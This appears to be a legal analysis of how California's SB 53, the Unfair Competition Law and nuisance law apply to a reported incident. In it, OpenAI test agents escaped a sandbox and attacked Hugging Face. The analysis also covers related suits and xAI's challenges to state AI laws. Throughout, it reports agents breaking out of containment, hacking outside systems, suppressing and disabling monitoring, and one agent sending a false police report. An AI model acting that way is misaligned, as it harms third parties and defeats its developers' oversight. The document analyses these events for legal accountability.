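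Other parts of the act weigh against the broad reading. The form for reporting an incident must ask whether it was "associated with internal use of a frontier model", so the drafters expected some reports about models that the public could not use. The broad reading would also exempt almost anything a model did during a hacking test, when developers deliberately remove its restraints. This condition seems the most clearly met of the three.

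### Did the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena thought this condition the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes an agent's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI, and the legislature can't have wanted a report about each of them. The attack injured nobody and cost relatively little, far short of the scale of disaster that the act defines as catastrophic.

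The lack of harm doesn't determine whether the incident must be reported, though. The other three categories already cover incidents that cause harm, so the fourth would add very little if it also required harm. OpenAI's models also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The definition of catastrophic risk lists both, but on a much larger scale.

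A court would also have to decide what baseline to use when judging whether the risk had increased. If the baseline is what the developer believed before the incident, the surprise of hundreds of agents coordinating an attack that nobody had asked for weighs heavily toward finding an increase. If the baseline is the normal rise in ability from one model to the next, OpenAI could argue that the incident was roughly what such models could be expected to do. The statute supports either reading, and this is the easiest ground on which to defend a conclusion that the incident was not reportable.

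All three conditions must hold, so a developer that reasonably doubts any one of them can decide it has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena object that this defeats the purpose of reporting. Often nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, without the information a report is supposed to produce.

### How the state answered

At a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told two California Assembly committees that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but neither Snow nor the spokesperson, as quoted by Mission Local, said which of the act's reporting conditions the incident did not meet.

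Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. If OpenAI discovered the incident by 21 July, when it announced it, the 15-day reporting period ended on 5 August at the latest. It might have ended much earlier if what OpenAI noticed in May counts as discovery. The act doesn't specify whether a developer "discovers" an incident when it learns of the event or when it learns the facts that make the event reportable. If discovery means learning those facts, new evidence of deception could start the 15-day period weeks after the event. A developer that has already reported may file an amended report when it learns more, but the act has no equivalent rule for a developer that first decided not to report.

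At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### What legal force does the office's answer have?

Snow's statement was an informal opinion that binds neither the attorney general nor a court. The Office of Emergency Services has almost no rulemaking power, so it cannot define "deceptive techniques" or exempt a type of incident. The act also gives the office no procedure for ruling on whether a developer should have reported something. The office's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a reporting portal and the text of the bill but offers no guidance on what counts as a critical safety incident. A judge might give the office's view some weight, but would still have to interpret the definition.

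Because of the statement, other developers now know that the agency that receives the reports did not expect a report about an incident involving an escape, a cyberattack and a breach of another company's systems. If the attorney general sued OpenAI for failing to report, the company would quote Snow. This would not be a complete defence, since SB 53 excuses good-faith mistakes only in a developer's statements. But a judge could reasonably hesitate to impose a large penalty for following an interpretation of the law that a state agency shared.

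### Who could contest it?

The attorney general is in the best position to decide whether an AI incident must be reported. The current attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack. California's voters elect the attorney general, while the Office of Emergency Services answers to the governor, so the two offices can disagree. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty for an unreported incident. Bonta could conclude that OpenAI owed the state a report regardless of what Snow said.

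Hugging Face cannot sue for that penalty, although it or others might have claims under older laws. Members of the public can report incidents to the office through the same portal as developers. The office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. California courts can order officials to carry out a clear legal duty, but they generally won't tell them how to use a discretionary power, and the office has no duty to decide whether a company should have reported. A retaliation suit by an OpenAI employee who had complained about a missing report could raise the question indirectly, but the court would not have to decide whether OpenAI had owed one.

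### Why these decisions seldom reach a court

When a developer decides that no report is due, there is usually no official decision that anyone could appeal. A few employees discuss the event, conclude that one of the conditions for reporting is missing, and file nothing. Most of the people who know about the event work for the company, and those who might object don't know that it happened. The July incident was unusual because the victim noticed the attack and announced it before OpenAI did. KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it, and found nobody in Sacramento or Washington who could answer.

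Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so an outsider cannot check whether a company filed one. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, but this will not include incidents that nobody reported.

Even an attorney general who learns of an incident later may struggle to prove that it was reportable. LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) points out that the three state laws require reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Proving either deception or increased risk depends on detailed records of what the models did, which the developer holds. The METR investigation depended on OpenAI for access, and it also used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to run one of the company's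 models, from the same family as a model that took part in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

A cautious company could avoid the problem by reporting whenever it is in doubt. The form asks only for the date, a brief description, whether the incident involved internal use, and why the incident qualifies. The last item may discourage unsure companies from reporting, because they have to argue in writing that their own model met a definition involving catastrophic risk. If they don't report, they risk a penalty of at most $1 million, and only if the attorney general finds out and wins in court.

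The state may also learn of some incidents from the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must submit every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries might include an escape that did not qualify as a critical safety incident. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for one, a company has a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all.

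### OpenAI's proposal and its critics

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

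This test would be much easier to apply than the current one. It doesn't mention deception or catastrophic risk, and it would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But it is closely fitted to that attack. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The test might not cover that incident, because a model can post to a public site without touching anyone's confidential information. It also wouldn't cover a model that deceived its developer without attacking an outsider.

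Some critics thought the proposal would help OpenAI against its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, said the extra staff and monitoring could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. It told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

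The strength of this objection depends on who would have to comply. A monitoring duty with the same revenue threshold as SB 53's framework duty would not apply to start-ups. If it covered every company that trains a frontier model, as the duty to report incidents does, smaller developers would have to do much of the same engineering work as large ones with far less money.

Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the specific request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. He found OpenAI's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved while the bill was pending.

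### Should an agency be able to refine the definition?

California now has to pass a new statute to correct one phrase in its definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena propose changing the wording and giving an agency a narrow power to make rules about incident reporting and unreleased models. The legislature would set the purpose and limits, and the agency could add new types of incident as they appeared or drop those that experts had come to understand well. Companies would also know more clearly what they had to report.

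Under the proposal, deception or loss of control would be enough to trigger a report. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure could also be enough on its own. To keep costs down, a company could send a short notice at first and a full account once it had dealt with the emergency. Many less urgent events could wait for a periodic report.

New York will be able to try something like this first. Once its law takes effect in January 2027, the new office in its Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to define "deceptive techniques" or set the baseline for measuring increased risk. Companies might then have to report an incident in New York but not in California, even though the two laws use the same words.

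### Did California change the law in 2026?

The legislature ended its session on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request, without changing the definition. It did pass two related bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state recognition of independent verification organisations and AI auditors (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Neither bill lets these organisations or auditors decide whether a developer must report an incident.

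On 18 September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the AI safety laws. One possible change was to expand the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. OpenAI could cite this as evidence, though fairly weak, that the existing definition did not cover the July attack. A governor's later view doesn't show what the legislature meant in 2025, and governments sometimes amend a law just to remove doubt.

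The agency's recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, replace companies' own standards with baseline standards set by the state, and let the state order the shutdown of a model in an emergency. Eight days earlier, Ziosi and colleagues had argued that California needed to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents.

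A definition based on loss of control would also be open to dispute. Arnold and Llerena list "loss of control" among the terms that are hard to define, and say it arguably did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. The models had left the sandbox and were attacking a company OpenAI had never meant them to target, but they were still working on the test OpenAI had given them.

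## Can a state or a campaign group sue under older law instead?

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials end a public nuisance. It doesn't mention SB 53. Four days earlier, four campaign groups had sued OpenAI and four of its rivals under the UCL alone.

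A plaintiff who sues under these older laws doesn't have to prove that the attack was a "critical safety incident". They are vague too, but courts have been interpreting them for decades.

### What does California accuse OpenAI of?

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading its customers and the public with assurances that it monitored its models robustly, strictly controlled its experiments, and ran them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent damage outside. But he alleges that for weeks it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports his allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed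 only 27.

Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. He noted that the company reported in October that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That report supports the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were wrong, but it also lets OpenAI reply that it tells the public when its controls fail.

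Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This resembles the SB 53 offence of failing to comply with a frontier AI framework, but the complaint's opening paragraphs neither name the policies nor mention SB 53. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a later paragraph, which describes the suit's purpose as enforcing "California's consumer protection laws" and abating the nuisance. The press reports describe only the same two claims. The caption doesn't quite rule out reliance on another statute, because a plaintiff who relies on one through the UCL pleads it as part of the UCL claim.

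Bonta had good reasons to avoid suing under SB 53. A suit over a missing incident report would have had to overcome the Office of Emergency Services' statement that no report was due, and a suit over the framework would have begun with a dispute over which document was the framework. Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), any published assurance can be the basis of a claim.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reproduces a fuller statement, in which the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also promised to keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office. But Bonta says OpenAI answered his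 subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of messages to outsiders.

The point about other labs could help OpenAI defend its precautions, which are harder to call unreasonable if nobody in the industry can reliably contain these models. It doesn't help with the charge of deception, because a company that cannot contain its models can still avoid claiming that it does.

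### What does the Unfair Competition Law prohibit?

A business practice breaks the UCL if it is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Lawyers call these the three prongs, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one.

A practice is unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) if it breaks some other law. The California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999) that the UCL "borrows" violations of other laws and makes them independently actionable. Public prosecutors can borrow safety rules in this way. In *Solus Industrial Innovations v. Superior Court* (2018), the court let a district attorney seek UCL penalties for alleged breaches of workplace safety standards after an explosion killed two workers.

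Bonta could borrow SB 53 in the same way, but he would then have to prove a violation of SB 53, and the court would have to interpret its disputed terms. He could instead borrow California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, since the agents broke into other people's systems. Most offences in that section require the defendant to act "knowingly". A court would have to decide whether a company knowingly enters a computer when its agents do so without instructions, which may be no easier than deciding whether a model was deceptive.

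A practice is "fraudulent" under the UCL if it is likely to deceive the public. Despite the word, the state doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the statement and lost money. The court asks how a reasonable member of the audience would have understood the statement. That is the established test under this prong, though it was only one of several possible approaches to interpreting a developer's framework.

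The law covers a company's statements about how it works as well as about what it sells. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a suit go ahead over Nike's public defence of working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. OpenAI's descriptions of its testing are similar, although OpenAI may have constitutional defences.

Much would depend on the exact words. If OpenAI said a sandbox had no internet connection, an engineer could check that. "Robust monitoring" is harder to test, and courts often dismiss vague boasts as puffery that no reasonable person would rely on. The audience would matter too. A security researcher might read "isolated" as a technical claim and know how often isolation fails, while an ordinary ChatGPT user might take it as a promise that nothing could get out.

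Unlike SB 53, this prong has no exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest and careful company could still be liable. OpenAI might argue that the legislature protected these statements in 2025 and that Bonta cannot use an older law to get around the protection, but it would probably lose. The argument has some basis in *Cel-Tech*, which held that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL against conduct that another law clearly permits. But the court distinguished between permitting conduct and merely not prohibiting it, and SB 53's exemption seems to do only the second. SB 53 also provides that its duties are cumulative with those under other laws and that it does not limit existing remedies.

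The unfair prong covers practices that break no specific law and deceive nobody. California's lower courts have used at least three tests for it in consumer cases, and the state's Supreme Court has not chosen between them:

- a balancing test, which weighs the harm from a practice against its usefulness;
- a "tethering" test, which asks whether the practice violates a public policy found in a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation;
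- a test taken from federal consumer law, which asks whether consumers suffered a substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that other benefits did not outweigh.

The choice of test could decide the case. Under the balancing test, a judge would weigh the value of testing a model's hacking ability, which helps defenders as well as OpenAI, against the danger of doing it in a weak sandbox. Under the tethering test, Bonta could cite SB 53, which aims partly to limit catastrophic risk, as evidence of public policy, and he might not have to prove that OpenAI broke it. The federal test may suit him least because the main victims were organisations whose systems the agents entered, and it is unclear how many consumers suffered a substantial injury.

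### Is dangerous testing a public nuisance?

Public nuisance is an old doctrine that officials have used against polluted rivers, blocked roads and disorderly houses. Under the Civil Code and the cases interpreting it, the state has to show that:

- a condition harms health or interferes with people's comfort or their use of property;
- it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once;
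- the interference is substantial and unreasonable, which usually means that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct;
- the defendant created the condition or helped to create it, and was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

Bonta doesn't have to show that 50 people could have died or that a model deceived its developer. But "substantial", "unreasonable" and "considerable number" are all open to argument, and it isn't obvious what the condition is. If it is the July attack, it ended long ago and affected few people directly. Xinhua reported that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. If the condition is OpenAI's continuing practice of testing dangerous models without adequate controls, far more people are exposed, but most haven't been harmed so far.

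Bonta relies mainly on the continuing practice. He argues that almost any product or service that uses the internet could be at risk in a future loss of control, and that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against a company's unsafe experiments. The other incidents he lists suggest that the July attack was not a one-off. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions intrusions at a software repository and the Wikimedia Foundation, and one in which agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. Courts can stop a nuisance before it does its worst damage, but they generally want more than a theoretical possibility of harm.

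The state's best precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), in which a California appeal court held three companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing that it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But lead paint was present in many thousands of homes, where it was poisoning children. In 2021, an Orange County judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers because the local governments had not proved that misleading marketing caused the harm. OpenAI would have trouble denying that its agents caused the July attack. Its better argument is that one attack, or even 80 incidents, does not substantially interfere with the rights of the general public.

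If Bonta wins, the judge has to write an order that ends the nuisance. In the lead paint case, the companies had to pay into a fund for inspecting and repairing homes. An order against OpenAI would probably deal with how the company isolates and monitors models during testing. SB 53 leaves those choices to the developer, so the judge would set a safety standard that the legislature had declined to set. The judge would later decide whether OpenAI had met it.

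### How large could the penalties be?

Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation of the UCL by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. One defendant would have to commit 400 UCL violations to match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. If the court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant.

A court could also count violations by how many times a misleading statement reached people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI has so many users that the same method could produce a very large penalty, though judges have wide discretion to set a lower one. Bonta also wants OpenAI to pay restitution and give up profits from the alleged violations.

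Unlike SB 53, the UCL lets district attorneys and the attorneys of some large cities seek penalties on behalf of the public, so they can argue their own interpretation of a company's safety promises in court without waiting for the attorney general.

### Does a judge or a jury decide?

In a state UCL case, the judge decides both the law and the facts. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties and an injunction under the UCL. The court reasoned that a flexible standard such as "unfair" calls for the kind of judgment judges exercise. A suit to abate a nuisance doesn't normally go to a jury either. One judge in San Francisco may therefore decide both whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading and whether its testing was unreasonable.

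Federal court could differ, because the US Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987) that a defendant facing civil penalties there has a constitutional right to a jury on liability. The choice of court can therefore change who interprets a safety promise, even if the same state law applies.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The state's lawyers took care to keep the case out of federal court. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims, four of which allege deceptive and unfair trade practices. The others include negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

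In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, filed in a state court in Highlands County, the state "expressly disavowed" any claim under federal law. A defendant can usually move a case to federal court if the claim arises under federal law or if the parties are citizens of different states. A state is not a citizen of itself for this purpose, so OpenAI cannot use the second ground. To move the case, it would probably have to show that a claim phrased as a matter of Florida law depends on a federal question.

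Florida's lawyers cited federal statutes, but said they did so only to show the "public policy and standards" behind the state claims. California could cite SB 53 for much the same purpose. In Florida, however, the negligence and product liability claims would ordinarily go to a jury, so twelve or fewer people from a rural county might decide what a reasonable AI company would have done.

### Can campaign groups bring the same kind of case?

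The plaintiffs in the suit of 12 November are four nonprofits: the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), they want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models.

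Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the developers have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm and no reliable way to control their systems. The groups describe several recent incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Much of their other evidence is the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and the company told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

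Bonta says OpenAI made its work sound safer than it was. The groups argue almost the reverse, that the companies were right about how dangerous their work is. The groups would therefore struggle to use the fraudulent prong, at least for these statements, because they can't easily call a warning deceptive while insisting that it is true. They can more easily argue that the companies' conduct is unfair or unlawful.

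First, though, they have to show they are entitled to sue. Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public. California's voters ended that with Proposition 64, and a private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property" as a result of the practice. Hugging Face could probably meet this test if it paid people to respond to the attack. A campaign group worried about future attacks would find it harder. It can't rely on its members' losses, because the California Supreme Court held in *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009) that an organisation must have suffered a loss of its own.

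A more recent case gives the groups a way to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that this could count as lost money or property because the association had acted to protect an existing mission and the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

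The AI groups could try to show that their staff dropped other work to deal with the developers' practices. The companies will probably reply that these groups campaign about AI anyway, and that no specific spending resulted from any one company's conduct. The second objection seems stronger, because the groups must trace a loss to each of the five defendants. A group that had spent money securing its own systems after an intrusion would have a much simpler case.

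### Can a private plaintiff borrow SB 53?

A group with standing might try to use SB 53 through the unlawful prong. Only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalty, so the companies would argue that the legislature chose a single enforcer and that private plaintiffs can't avoid that choice by relabelling the claim. They could cite *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013). In that case, the California Supreme Court said that private plaintiffs may not base a UCL claim on the state's list of unfair insurance practices, because an earlier decision had barred private suits under that law. But the court let the policyholder's case continue because it rested on other grounds, including false advertising.

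Several cases would support the groups. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court allowed a private UCL suit over cigarette sales to children, although the ban was a criminal law with no private right to sue. Proposition 64 later changed who has standing, but not the rule that a UCL suit can be based on a violation of another law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the court let customers base a UCL suit on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it. The court reasoned that a UCL plaintiff is enforcing the UCL, which has its own more limited remedies, and not the other law.

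The wording of SB 53 also favours the groups. The restriction applies to the civil penalty, which private UCL plaintiffs can't get anyway, since they can seek only an injunction and restitution. California's legislature blocked borrowing in the state's consumer privacy law, which says that nothing in it can be the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no such sentence. On balance, a private plaintiff with standing can probably borrow SB 53, though no appeal court has decided the point.

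This would help the groups less than it seems. A court might order a developer that broke its framework to follow it, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to stop building models. An order to stop building them altogether would have to rest on the UCL's unfair prong or on some other law. Judges can decline to hear a UCL claim that would require them to do a regulator's work or settle a complex question of policy. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeal court refused for this reason to calculate and enforce minimum nursing hours in care homes.

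The groups could answer that California has no AI regulator with the power to decide whether a model is too dangerous to build, so the court would not be interfering with a regulator's work. But the lack of a regulator also means nobody has given the judge a standard to apply. A judge is much more likely to order one company to keep a specific promise than to stop five companies from developing AI.

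### Promises made by agreement

Bonta already had safety commitments from OpenAI that did not depend on SB 53 or the UCL. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets. When the company restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta, who in return agreed not to oppose the plan in court. Delaware's attorney general reached a similar settlement with the company.

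Under these terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls who sits on the board of the business. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can stop a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

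OpenAI can rewrite its frontier AI framework whenever it likes, but it can't change this agreement on its own. The rules of interpretation are also clearer, because a court would try to find what both parties intended when they signed, and could look at drafts and letters from the negotiations. The rule that unclear terms are read against the party that wrote them would matter less, since lawyers for both sides worked on the text.

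The agreement mostly sets out who makes decisions and leaves the hardest questions to them. It doesn't specify, for example, how strong a sandbox must be. Stopping a release would not have prevented the July attack, because at least one of the models was still unreleased. The committee might have prevented it by using its broader power to require safeguards, but it does not necessarily have a duty to use that power. If OpenAI's directors put growth ahead of safety, as Bonta now alleges, that could breach the agreement, but proving it would require evidence of what they considered.

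Members of the public generally can't enforce such an agreement, so its meaning depends largely on what OpenAI and the attorney general's office will accept. They could settle the November lawsuit in a similar way, with specific promises about testing in place of the UCL's vague standards. If the settlement became a court judgment, a judge would ultimately decide what those promises meant.

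## How do AI companies use unclear wording in court?

OpenAI is a defendant in Bonta's lawsuit, but a developer can also sue first. It can ask a judge to block a law before anyone enforces it, citing the law's unclear wording as one argument. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought such suits against California, Colorado and Minnesota between December 2025 and July 2026. The California case, which has gone furthest, concerns AB 2013, a law on training data. Much of the case depends on how much detail a "high-level summary" must contain.

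### When can a company raise each argument?

To sue before a law is enforced, a company must show that it faces a credible threat of a penalty. It usually asks for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law against it until the case ends. A judge will generally grant one only if the company is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair.

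Unclear wording makes the threat easier to show, because a company that can't tell what a law requires can't be sure it complies. But it can make the injunction harder to get, because a judge can't easily find that a law requires too much before knowing what it requires.

| Argument | The company's claim | When it is available | What a win brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | The law doesn't tell people what it requires, or lets officials enforce it as they please | Before or after enforcement | The state can't enforce the unclear part |
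| Compelled speech | The state is forcing the company to speak without a good enough reason | Before or after enforcement | The disclosure duty falls |
| Taking of trade secrets | Forced publication destroys valuable property without compensation | Before or after enforcement, if the law really requires the secrets | The company keeps its secrets or gets paid for them |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state's | Before or after enforcement, but only if there is a federal law to do it | The state law gives way |
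| Lack of fair notice | The company could not have known at the time what the law required | Once the state seeks a penalty | No penalty for past conduct, though the law survives |

A company that waits too long may lose its chance of an injunction. xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026 over a ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures. The ban was due to take effect on 1 August. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an emergency order because xAI had asked for it only three days before that date. In September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed to sue. xAI has appealed. Not every judge is this strict about delay. xAI sued California 15 months after Newsom signed AB 2013 and three days before it took effect, and the judge ruled on the merits of its claims.

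### What is a "high-level summary"?

AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post "a high-level summary of the datasets used in the development" of the system. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its rough size, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53, and covers systems released since January 2022. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the law has no penalty clause, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

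In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI's lawyers complained that the company could not know whether a summary must be "100 words or 100 pages". The law doesn't define "dataset", so it might mean each separate collection or the public internet as a whole. Where the law requires developers to say whether the data includes copyrighted material, they might be able to answer just "yes". The twelve topics are not a complete list. The law also refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which could cover much more.

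xAI had a reason to stress the strictest reading. A company accused of posting too little would normally argue that the law asks for very little. But a company trying to have a law struck down does better if the law seems to demand a lot.

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court in central California refused the injunction in early March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints long extracts from the order. Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but pointed out that a precise list of topics follows it. He noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that people in the industry found it ambiguous. He did not object to the list being open-ended, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for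 the western states, had upheld laws that listed no factors at all.

Bernal did not decide how "training" differs from "development", because that would take evidence about what legislators intended and how the industry uses the words. He also declined to decide whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from others. xAI had not alleged that it had any, and Bernal treated the case as a challenge only to the law's effect on xAI, although the motion had also challenged the law on its face. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that elsewhere in the order he faulted the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

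Courts are fairly tolerant of unclear business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that businesses can study the relevant laws and can often ask officials what a law means. The Court also tolerates more uncertainty when the penalties are civil, and less when a law threatens free speech. xAI therefore tied vagueness to speech, arguing that nervous developers would disclose more than the law requires, or drop datasets that California might consider biased.

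If a developer challenged SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" as too vague, courts would show the same tolerance. The developer's best precedent might be *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury, mainly because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime. The developer could argue that SB 53 similarly makes it estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. But the court also said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. California could reply that SB 53 does this, because it asks what a particular company should have foreseen from its own tests. Juries decide similar questions in ordinary negligence cases.

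### Does forced publication take a company's property?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. xAI argued that the sources and size of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are valuable because rivals don't know them, and that publishing them would permanently destroy that value. It relied on *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients.

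The claim depends on what a company could reasonably have expected to keep secret. AB 2013 also covers models built before it passed, which helps xAI because it began building its models in 2023, before the bill was introduced. A developer that trains a model today already knows about the law, so its claim would be much weaker.

xAI's claim about its secrets also depends on how much detail the law requires. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted disclosures that look general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts those as sufficient, xAI would have to explain why a similar page would reveal its secrets. Bernal found that xAI had standing to sue but had not shown that it was likely to win on this claim or either of the other two (CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026)).

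The same claim would be weaker against SB 53 because developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls this a "safety valve" and notes it may also reduce transparency.

### Does forced disclosure violate free speech?

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and it covers companies and statements of fact. How strongly it does so depends on which of three tests a court applies:

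- Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. Few laws survive this.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Courts use this for much commercial speech and call it the *Central Hudson* test.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, the state can require factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service if the rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

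xAI asked for strict scrutiny. It argued that AB 2013 dictates what developers must say and favours some views over others, since the law exempts systems for security, aircraft and national defence. It also cited a legislative analysis that hoped disclosure would help people find bias in AI systems. Consumers, it added, care how a model performs and can do little with facts about its training.

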